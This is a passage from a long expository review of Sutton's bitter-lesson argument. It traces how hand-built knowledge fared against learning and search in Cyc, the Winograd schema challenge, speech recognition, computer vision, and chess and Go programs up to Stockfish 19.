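
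Outsiders could not settle the matter because Cycorp published no results on public benchmarks. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. They could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense and how much with specialised subjects such as medical records. The company released part of the knowledge base for free as OpenCyc, but stopped distributing it in 2017. Stephen Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but Wolfram had never managed to use it.

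Cycorp's secrecy makes Cyc a weaker test of hand-building than its size suggests. Still, Cycorp never demonstrated a machine that learned by reading, though as a company that needed customers it had good reason to publicise one.

### The case for the defence

Lenat never accepted that the method had failed. He saw statistical learning as an attempt to get a "free lunch", and argued that systems trained to find patterns in text could produce plausible sentences without being able to reason through several steps or justify their conclusions. He said Cyc could do both because each of its conclusions rested on assertions that people could read and correct.

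In a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus called Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and noted that few AI companies have lasted nearly as long. He thought Lenat had chosen the right problem but had not found a way across "the mountain of common sense". Marcus also quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus said that industry now has many knowledge bases with a billion facts, but that Cyc can still express a wider range of human thoughts than any of them. Most of those larger collections hold simple facts that link two things, such as a city and its country. CycL can also state that one person believes that another wanted something, or that a rule has exceptions.

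In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) trace the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge back to Cyc and argue for a new attempt. Their group includes Forbus and several people who once worked on Cyc.

Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with Marcus, proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could reject a model's answers when they contradicted its assertions, and could generate large numbers of true sentences for training. The model could translate English into CycL and suggest new assertions for people to review. Language models have also been paired with planners, which can guarantee that a plan is valid because they have complete rules for what counts as a valid step. Cyc cannot offer the same guarantee for an answer because its assertions are true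 only by default.

Translating English into CycL had always been the main obstacle, and the proposal to use language models for it undermines Lenat's original argument. He had started Cyc because he believed that a machine could not understand English without a large store of hand-written common sense. By 2023 Cyc had such a store but still could not read well, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that language models were often better at it. To put "the box is in the pen" into CycL, a translator has to choose between two meanings of "pen". A model that makes such choices reliably has already acquired much of the knowledge that Cyc was meant to supply. Cyc might still be useful for long chains of reasoning that somebody needs to audit, but that is a much smaller role than Lenat had planned.

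### The Winograd schema challenge

Lenat's claim that statistics could not resolve ambiguities of this kind was open to an outside test. In 1995 he asked how a machine could tell whom "they" refers to in these two sentences:

- The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.
- The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.

Changing one word changes the answer. Lenat wrote that statistics about how often words occur together "do not resolve such questions", but that anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrators finds them trivial. The example is adapted from one by Terry Winograd, who wrote about language understanding in the early 1970s.

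In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a set of such pairs, the Winograd schema challenge, as an alternative to Turing's test. They chose sentences that people find easy and tried to exclude any that a program could answer by looking up which words usually appear together. They expected that a machine would need common sense to do well. At the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing.

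Three years later, several learned systems exceeded 90 per cent. Their developers had trained large language models on ordinary text, then on problems of the same type. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, accepted the result in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Lenat had often described these problems as a test of true understanding, but Cycorp never published a score for Cyc.

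The result refutes Lenat's prediction about pronouns, at least if "statistics" includes what a large neural network learns from text. Nobody wrote rules about police and demonstrators for these systems. But the result does not show that they reasoned as people do. Some of the sentences were easier than intended. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, a program can pick the lions just because "predators" occurs more often near "lions" than near "zebras". The original sentences had also been online for years, so some may have been in the training data.

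Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove such clues in a larger test, WinoGrande, which has about 44,000 problems. They used a program to filter out problems that could be solved by word association. People scored 94 per cent, while the best model at the time scored 79 per cent. The gap suggests that the high scores on the original test came partly from shortcuts, but 79 per cent was still far above chance, and later models closed most of the gap.

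Marcus objected in 2023 that language models would answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another. A test that includes each question only once cannot detect this. As of 2026, the leading models get nearly all everyday text questions right when each is scored once. They do less well when they must answer correctly across all repeated tries and rewordings, or when the answer depends on a picture. A system like Cyc should give the same answer to the same CycL query every time, but something first has to translate every wording of the question into that query. Its assertions also don't help it recognize what is in a picture.

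## Speech and image recognition

Few people can say how they tell "till" from "tell", or how they recognise a friend's face. If Dreyfus and Moravec were right about such skills, recognising speech and images should be among the hardest skills to capture in written knowledge. Sutton also cites both as cases, and researchers have measured error rates in both fields for decades, so his account can be checked against the figures.

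### The ARPA speech programme

In 1971 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, began a five-year programme on understanding speech. Its goal was to have a system by 1976 that could follow connected sentences from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. The speakers were allowed to sit in a quiet room and keep to one narrow subject and an artificial grammar.

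The task was still hard because each uncertain sound multiplies the number of possible phrases. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who is unsure whether a speaker said "till" or "tell", and then "rings" or "brings". That leaves four possible phrases, and ten such uncertainties would leave 1,024. The competing programs all used knowledge of pronunciation, grammar and the subject to rule out most of the possibilities, but they applied it in different ways.

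Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, divided its knowledge among independent modules. One proposed words from syllables, while others joined words into phrases or predicted the next word. The modules exchanged hypotheses through a common store called the blackboard, and a scheduler ran whichever step looked most promising. In one experiment this scheduling cut the error rate from 48 to 29 per cent and more than halved the computing time.

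The company Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") to handle questions about travel. Its modules called each other directly. Its most interesting search method guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found was the one it would rate highest.

Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, combined its knowledge into a single network before processing any speech. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar that allows "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". Each of the six possible sentences is a path through the network. The program replaces each word with a diagram of its possible pronunciations and adjusts the joins, because sounds change where words meet. Harpy's full network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compile.

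To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path that best fitted the sound, using a method now called beam search. If the best path so far scored 80 and the permitted gap was 10, for example, Harpy kept every path that scored at least 70 and dropped the rest. The search was quick when one path was far ahead, because Harpy kept few others, but when hundreds had close scores it kept them all until later sounds separated them. Harpy typically had to examine only about 3 per cent of the network.

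Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results, which include a fourth system from the System Development Corporation (SDC):

| System | Vocabulary | Average number of words that could come next | Test sentences | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 (simpler grammar) or 46 | 22 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
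| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 54 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met ARPA's target. HWIM's score makes it look much worse than it was, because its grammar allowed far more words at each point and it had no practice sentences from its speakers. Harpy and Hearsay-II worked on the same task, but Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate represents only two mistakes in 22 sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives Hearsay-II's error on the simpler grammar as 16 per cent, measured on about 100 sentences that the team had already used to develop it.

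Hearsay-II's designers thought Harpy won for three reasons. It was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer, so it seldom discarded the right one. It had better rules for the joins between words, an advantage they called an accident of history. It had also been tested and tuned much more, partly because each test took less computation.

### Sutton's account of the competition

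Sutton wrote that newer statistical methods, which did much more computation, beat methods based on human knowledge in this competition. Harpy's design and results support only part of his account.

The statistical system was Dragon, which James Baker built as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. It used a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a series of states, such as the sounds in a word, that the program cannot observe directly. Dragon worked out the most likely series from acoustic measurements, using the probabilities of moving from each state to the next and of each state producing those measurements.

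Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, reported that Dragon got 49 per cent of utterances and 83 per cent of words right on five tasks with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. Reddy reported that Hearsay-I, the hand-built predecessor of Hearsay-II, got 31 per cent of sentences right over a similarly wide range of tasks. Dragon was more accurate but five to ten times slower, because it searched every path through its network. It also used written knowledge, since Baker's thesis includes a phonetic dictionary and a set of grammars.

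Bruce Lowerre designed Harpy after comparing these two programs. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. Harpy also replaced Dragon's exhaustive search with a search of only the best few paths. It learned its pronunciations and its templates for individual sounds partly from recordings, by semi-automatic methods. People wrote the grammar and the rules for joining words.

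The winner therefore combined written knowledge, search and some learning, and it used less computing per second of speech than any of its rivals. Its success supports Sutton's view of search but does not show that statistics beat human knowledge. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, also remembered the competition as a statistical victory. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he called Dragon "clearly the best" system and Harpy the best of the rest. That ranking does not fit the results reported in the 1970s. Statistical methods took over speech recognition after the competition, largely through Jelinek's group.

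### Choosing the likeliest words

IBM started its speech group in 1972 because it feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for every existing purpose, and speech recognition promised to need a great deal of computing. Jelinek's group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The recogniser receives the sound A and looks for the words W with the highest probability given that sound. By Bayes' theorem, these are the words that maximise

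P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, from the acoustic model, is the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The second, from the language model, is the probability that anyone would say them at all. Suppose that a speaker slurs a vowel and the recogniser is considering two sentences. The numbers here are invented:

| Candidate | P(A given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Till Bob to ring | 0.006 | 0.00000002 | 0.00000000012 |
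| Tell Bob to ring | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.00000004 |

The sound fits "till" slightly better, but people are much more likely to say "tell Bob to ring", so "tell" scores more than 300 times as high overall.

IBM's first experiments used an artificial grammar, which gave P(W) exactly. Around 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence and needed a model of ordinary English. Jelinek recalled that the linguist Stan Petrick told them, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but that he never made one. The group instead estimated each word's probability from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams. If "tell Bob" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "to" comes next in 90 of them, the probability of "to" after "tell Bob" is 0.45.

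This breaks down when a perfectly good sequence never occurs in the text, because its probability is then zero and the recogniser can never choose it. The group's remedy was to blend the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences. Say that the text contains "tell Fatima" but never "tell Fatima to", that "to" follows "Fatima" 10 per cent of the time, and that "to" makes up 2.5 per cent of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is

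0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0325

The method needed a lot of text, which was hard to find in electronic form. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that IBM's largest supply was 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case.

Jelinek's group also introduced perplexity, a measure of how hard a task is. ARPA's researchers had counted how many words could come next, however unlikely some of them were. If four words could come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the ARPA count is 4, but the perplexity is about 3.4 because the choice is easier than one between four equally likely words. Developers still use perplexity to measure how well a language model predicts text.

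By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system had to be trained for each speaker. Jelinek recalled that it ran in close to real time, but Haigh reports that a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

Jelinek's systems depended on knowledge of language that people had written down, although he joked that they improved every time he fired a linguist. A dictionary listed each word's pronunciation using about 50 basic sounds. Because neighbouring sounds affect how people pronounce each one, his team modelled each sound together with the ones before and after it. That made 125,000 (50³) combinations, too many to estimate separately, so a statistical procedure sorted similar ones into groups.

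Members of Jelinek's group were "sure" that a proper grammatical model would beat trigrams, and they paid for a large collection of sentences that people had parsed by hand. Taking account of parts of speech did not help. Some more elaborate language models did, but Jelinek thought the improvement did not justify the complication once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. This is close to the pattern Sutton described, in which a clever refinement helps until more data makes it unnecessary.

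### How speech recognition lost its phonemes

Statistical speech recognisers became standard and reached home computers in the 1990s, but they remained much worse than people. Lippmann (1997) compared the two on six collections of speech, with vocabularies from ten words to more than 65,000. On telephone conversations, machines got about 43 per cent of words wrong and people about 4 per cent.

Neural networks brought the next large improvement. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups, reported results on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. After training on 309 hours of speech, the older acoustic model got 27.4 per cent of words wrong, while a neural network trained on the same recordings got 18.5 per cent wrong. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6 per cent.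 The network replaced only the part of the system that scored how well each possible sound fitted the recording. The hidden Markov model, the pronunciation dictionary and the hand-designed acoustic measurements remained.

The pronunciation dictionary was the next component to become optional. In 2014 Awni Hannun and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu presented Deep Speech, a network that turned sound directly into letters. It used neither a list of pronunciations nor phonemes, the basic units of sound that separate one word from another. But a system Microsoft announced in 2016, which matched the 5.9 per cent error rate of professional transcribers on a Switchboard test, still used a pronunciation dictionary. Google put a recogniser without one on its phones in 2019.

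Of the handcrafted parts of speech recognisers, acoustic features have lasted longest. Most recognisers receive the energy in a series of frequency bands rather than the raw sound wave. Engineers space the bands more finely at low pitches, where human hearing is more sensitive to differences. In 2020 Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook showed with wav2vec 2.0 that a network could learn its own features from the raw wave. After training on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts and then only ten minutes of transcribed speech, it got 4.8 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings of audiobooks. Yet OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, still used the frequency bands.

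Learned recognisers can be brittle too. Whisper's developers compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on audiobooks. Both got 2.7 per cent of words wrong on clear audiobook recordings. Across a range of other recordings, the average error rate rose to 29.3 per cent for wav2vec 2.0 and 12.8 per cent for Whisper. Whisper's much broader training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, also found that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said.

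By 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which attaches a speech network to an existing language model, averaged a word error rate of 5.6 per cent on a public comparison covering several kinds of English speech. That November, Meta released a system that works from the raw waveform and covers more than 1,600 languages. In 78 per cent of those languages, it got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong. Writing a pronunciation dictionary for each language would have taken an enormous amount of expert work, so this is strong evidence for the argument that handcrafting takes too much labour. People still had to record and transcribe speech in each language, but a fluent speaker can do that without being able to explain how the language works.

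### Hand-designed features and ImageNet

Computer vision went through a similar change, but more abruptly. In the 2000s, researchers usually designed the features by hand and let a program learn how to combine them. The best known of these features was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced in 1999. It describes an image in four steps:

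1. Find distinctive spots, such as corners and blobs, at several sizes.
2. Work out the main direction in which the brightness changes around each spot, and measure everything else relative to it, so that turning the picture makes little difference.
3. Divide the area around the spot into a 4 × 4 grid, and record how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square.
4. Store the resulting 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers as the description of the spot.

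Two photographs of the same building contain many spots with similar descriptions, even if the photographer has moved. Recognising buildings or dogs in general is harder because the details differ from one to the next. Researchers therefore trained classifiers on large numbers of such descriptions.

The annual ImageNet competition tested image-recognition programs on photographs from 1,000 categories and supplied about 1.2 million labelled examples for training. A program made five guesses for each picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with 15.3 per cent, using neural networks that learned their own features. The runner-up, which relied on SIFT and other hand-designed features,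 scored 26.2 per cent.

The winning entry combined seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images. A single network trained without the extra images had an error rate of about 18 per cent and would still have won easily. Each network had 60 million parameters and took five or six days to train on two graphics processors made for video games. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4 per cent.

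Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had already used this type of network to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, and Haigh notes that the company NCR built their technology into cheque-reading machines in 1996. By 2012 researchers had far more computing power and a far larger set of labelled images, as Sutton's argument would predict. Labelling the images took a great deal of human work, but ordinary people could do it online without knowing anything about vision.

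Sutton wrote that researchers have discarded SIFT and the other early methods. That is true of object recognition, but programs that reconstruct a building in three dimensions from photographs still often use SIFT. These programs have to find the same physical point in several photographs, which is what Lowe designed SIFT to do.

### What convolution assumes

The 2012 networks learned their features, but people designed their overall structure. They used convolution, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks cites convolution as human knowledge central to one of deep learning's most celebrated successes.

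Some arithmetic shows how much this knowledge saves. Take a black-and-white image of 200 × 200 pixels and a layer that produces one output for each pixel. Ignoring the edges, the number of parameters depends on what the designer assumes:

- If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer needs 40,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 billion parameters.
- If each output depends only on a nearby square of 5 × 5 pixels, it needs 40,000 × 25 = 1 million.
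- If every position also uses the same detector, it needs 25.

The last two cases assume that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears. Using the same detector at every position also reduces the number of examples required. If a convolutional network needs 50 pictures of an ear to learn to detect one, the ears can be anywhere in those pictures. A network that had to learn separately for each of 200 positions would need 10,000.

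Krizhevsky's team added more knowledge through the training data. They trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, with 2,048 possible versions, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after these changes. Without the copies, the network would have fitted the training pictures too closely.

### Vision transformers

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested how well a network could recognise images without most of the structure built into convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* describes their vision transformer, which adapts a design made for text. The transformer cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each patch's numbers using information from all the other patches, giving some more weight than others. The network learns how to choose these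 weights, so it can combine information from distant patches as easily as from neighbouring ones.

The network learned even the arrangement of the patches from examples. It had an adjustable label for each position, and these labels began with no information about which positions were next to each other. After training, neighbouring positions had similar labels.

This freedom required much more data. After training on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet set, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images they were roughly level, and with 300 million they were ahead. The largest one then correctly labelled 88.6 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures, against 87.5 per cent for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much computing to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded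 that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (built-in structure).

Later work weakened that conclusion. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer on the standard ImageNet set and raised its accuracy from 77.9 to 83.1 per cent, mainly by distorting and mixing the training pictures more heavily. The network needed no extra photographs, but people had to decide which distortions leave a picture's content unchanged. Accuracy rose further when the transformer also learned to imitate a convolutional network, which gave it some of the benefit of the convolutional network's built-in structure.

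In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images. Their best network reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, about as good as vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computing.

Built-in structure and data are therefore partly interchangeable. An assumption about images saves a network from learning the same thing from examples, and it helps less as the number of examples grows. But convolution had not become a handicap even with billions of images, although Sutton's argument about plateaus might suggest that it would, perhaps because its assumptions hold for nearly all photographs and leave the network free to learn everything else. SIFT is much more restrictive. For example, it records changes in brightness and ignores colour, so a classifier given only SIFT descriptions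 cannot learn to use colour, however many pictures it trains on.

### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far vision researchers had taken Sutton's advice. They sampled about 200 papers a year from the 2005 to 2024 meetings of CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. Three language models read each title and abstract and gave it up to ten points on each of five scales:

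- learning over engineering
- search over hand-made heuristics
- improvement with more computation
- generality
- reliance on fundamental principles instead of imitation of human or biological intelligence

Scores for learning and for improvement with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise in the same way. Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with its citation count. In 2015, an extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15 per cent more citations, and the total score explained 17 per cent of the variation in citations between papers. It explained much less in most other years, and almost nothing in 2010, 2011 and 2021.

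The rise in the scores is believable, but it mostly confirms that the field adopted deep learning. The instructions to the language models listed deep learning as an example of learning and hand-crafted features as an example of engineering, so an abstract could score well by mentioning the right method. The instructions also counted gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, as a form of search. If the models had applied that definition consistently, the search scores should have risen as neural networks took over.

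Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that they had no human experts to check the scores. The three language models' scores agreed reasonably well on four of the scales but hardly at all on fundamental principles, which still counted towards the total. The models may also have recognised famous papers and scored them accordingly. The link with citations is even weaker evidence, because researchers tend to cite papers that use the same methods as their own. Papers using a popular method would therefore be cited more, whether or not the method recognised images any better.

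## Chess and Go

Newell and Simon expected chess programs to improve by gaining knowledge and searching less. For the next two decades, the strongest programs instead improved mostly by searching more. Game programmers had run into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck early, and they found that a fast program with a little knowledge usually beat a slow one with more.

### Search and evaluation

A chess program has two main parts. One searches through possible moves and replies. The other, the evaluation function, scores the positions where the search stops, because the program can rarely search to the end of the game.

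In a traditional chess program, people choose what the evaluation function counts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists some of the features in Stockfish, a leading open-source program, such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum, measured in pawns. A knight is worth about three pawns and a rook about five.

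Suppose that White has three possible moves and Black has two replies to each. A positive score favours White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bring out a bishop | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B: take a knight | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| C: advance a pawn | 0 | Not examined | 0 or less |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so the value of each move is the lowest score in its row. Move B wins a knight, but Black can then take a rook, which leaves White with a score of 3 − 5 = −2. The program therefore plays A. If it had stopped searching as soon as White took the knight, it would have chosen B. To avoid such mistakes, programs keep following captures until the position is quiet before they score it.

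The program can skip Black's second reply to C because the first already limits White to 0, which is worse than the 0.2 from move A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move. With 35 moves in every position, looking eight moves ahead (four for each side) means scoring 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning reduces this to 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about three million. The best move is not known before the search, so the program orders moves using heuristics, such as trying captures of valuable pieces first.

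### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 chess chips, and examined an average of 200 million positions a second.

Deep Blue also contained a great deal of written knowledge. Its designers tried to include every feature that chess books use to judge a position, and added others to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns. The team had already accepted a slower search in an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, so that it could calculate in software some features that its chips lacked.

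Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, prepared Deep Blue's opening book of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves. The team also compiled an "extended book" automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. It added a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had often chosen and won with. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight from the extended book, all without searching. By the time Kasparov played a new move, on move 19, Deep Blue had a comfortable position.

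Kasparov knew far more about chess than Deep Blue's designers could write down, so the machine's advantage must have come mainly from search. But the search was useful only because people could write a reasonable way to score a chess position, which they could not do for Go.

### Why written evaluation failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering 3.9 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess.

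Evaluating positions was the bigger obstacle in Go. Counting pieces alone gives a chess program a rough estimate of who is winning. Go stones are all worth the same, and a stone's usefulness depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on a fight elsewhere on the board many moves later. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the failure of Go programs to the game's subtlety, which left researchers without any successful heuristics.

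From 2006 the best Go programs avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays a position out to the end many times, with partly random moves, and counts the wins. If White wins 60 times out of 100, the position scores 0.6 for White. The program then spends more time on the moves that are scoring well. These programs played like strong amateurs, but not like professionals.

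### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The London company DeepMind, which Google owns, kept the tree search and trained neural networks to guide it. AlphaGo's first network learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win. The designers also gave the networks some hand-made inputs, such as whether a move would start a successful ladder, a common capturing sequence. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

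AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and dropped the hand-made inputs. Its single network took in the recent positions of the stones and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training started from random parameters and repeated three steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a tree search before each move. The network suggests which moves to explore and scores the positions the search reaches.
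2. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities move closer to the share of the search that each move received.
3. The improved network plays the next games.

Say that only two moves are possible. The network gives each a probability of 0.5 and estimates the result at 0.2. The search then explores the first move 600 times and the second 200 times, so the target probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The program goes on to lose the game, which makes the result −1. Leaving out a small penalty for large parameters, the error is

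(−1 − 0.2)² − (0.75 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5) ≈ 1.44 + 0.69 = 2.13

The second part would have been only 0.56 if the network had given the moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Training towards these targets works because the search looks ahead, so it usually selects better moves than the network's first guess. The improved network then makes the next search better.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version first trained on human games.

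DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. The human games gave it a faster start, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from each Go position, because rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, which chess lacks because pawns move only forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero still won 61 per cent of its Go games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for more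 than four times as many.

In its first chess match, announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the conditions in a statement published in full in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its heuristics for spending extra time at critical moments. The version of Stockfish was a year old and had too little memory for the number of processes it was running. Romstad also called DeepMind's figure of four hours' training highly misleading, because DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games. He likened the match to comparing "apples to orangutans", though he accepted that AlphaZero could also have played better with more work.

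DeepMind then ran a match of 1,000 games with three hours for each side, 15 extra seconds per move, and hardware for Stockfish like that used in a computer championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, which is a score of 57.45 per cent. Chess players convert such scores into differences in Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The first match corresponds to a lead of about 100 points and the second to about 52. The critics were right that the conditions of the first match had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but AlphaZero was still stronger under better conditions. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with an opening book, and it won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth of Stockfish's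 time.

AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero's search was closer to the selective search Newell and Simon had wanted, although its knowledge came from 44 million games of self-play. It did not necessarily use less computation than Stockfish, because its network needed far more arithmetic per position and the two programs ran on different kinds of chip.

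For shogi, DeepMind supplied the new rules and ran the same training again for 12 hours. The result scored 91.2 per cent against the champion program, Elmo. To move a traditional chess program to shogi, experts would have to rewrite most of its evaluation, so this is good evidence for the claim that handcrafting costs too much labour. What people still supplied was much shorter:

- the rules, including how to tell when a game is over and who has won
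- the tree search
- a convolutional network, with inputs and outputs laid out like the board
- an encoding of facts that the board alone does not reveal, such as whether a player may still castle
- a few settings, such as how much to explore at random, scaled to the usual number of legal moves

### Stockfish replaces its written evaluation

Silver and colleagues suggested why neural networks had done badly in earlier chess programs. A network's score for a position is sometimes far off. Alpha-beta search can pass the largest such error up the tree to the choice of move. AlphaZero's search instead averages many scores, so errors tend to cancel out. Networks were also slower than hand-written formulas.

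Shogi programmers found a way round the problem of speed with a small network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the old square's contribution and adds the new one's, instead of recalculating the whole first layer. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor.

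Stockfish adopted NNUE, a neural network evaluation, on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match against the old evaluation, in which the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo. In a second match, with more time and more processor cores, it gained 89 Elo. Stockfish 12 followed the next month, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put it about 130 points above its predecessor.

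The first networks to replace the hand-written formula learned to predict scores from a search that used the formula. Later networks learned from the data of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's method.

The developers kept the old evaluation in the program, without improving it, until July 2023. They had hoped to find further uses for it in the network or the search, but none worked. *Remove classical evaluation*, from Next Chess Move, reproduces their explanation for deleting it: it took up about a quarter of the code and was used only to score nearly decided positions quickly. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo.

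By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation, which *SF wiki exploration* quotes. A player that far behind should score 19 per cent. The gap had been about 90 points in 2020, but part of the increase must be due to the developers' decision to stop working on the written version. The release notes, together with the project records that Next Chess Move reproduces, give the later gains:

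| Date | Release | Change to the evaluation | Gain over the previous major version |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Stockfish 16.1 | First release without the written evaluation | Up to 27 Elo |
| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 | New inputs for which pieces are under threat; training on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela | Up to 46 Elo |
| September 2026 | Stockfish 19 | New inputs for pairs of pawns; some threat inputs removed as redundant | Up to 44 Elo |

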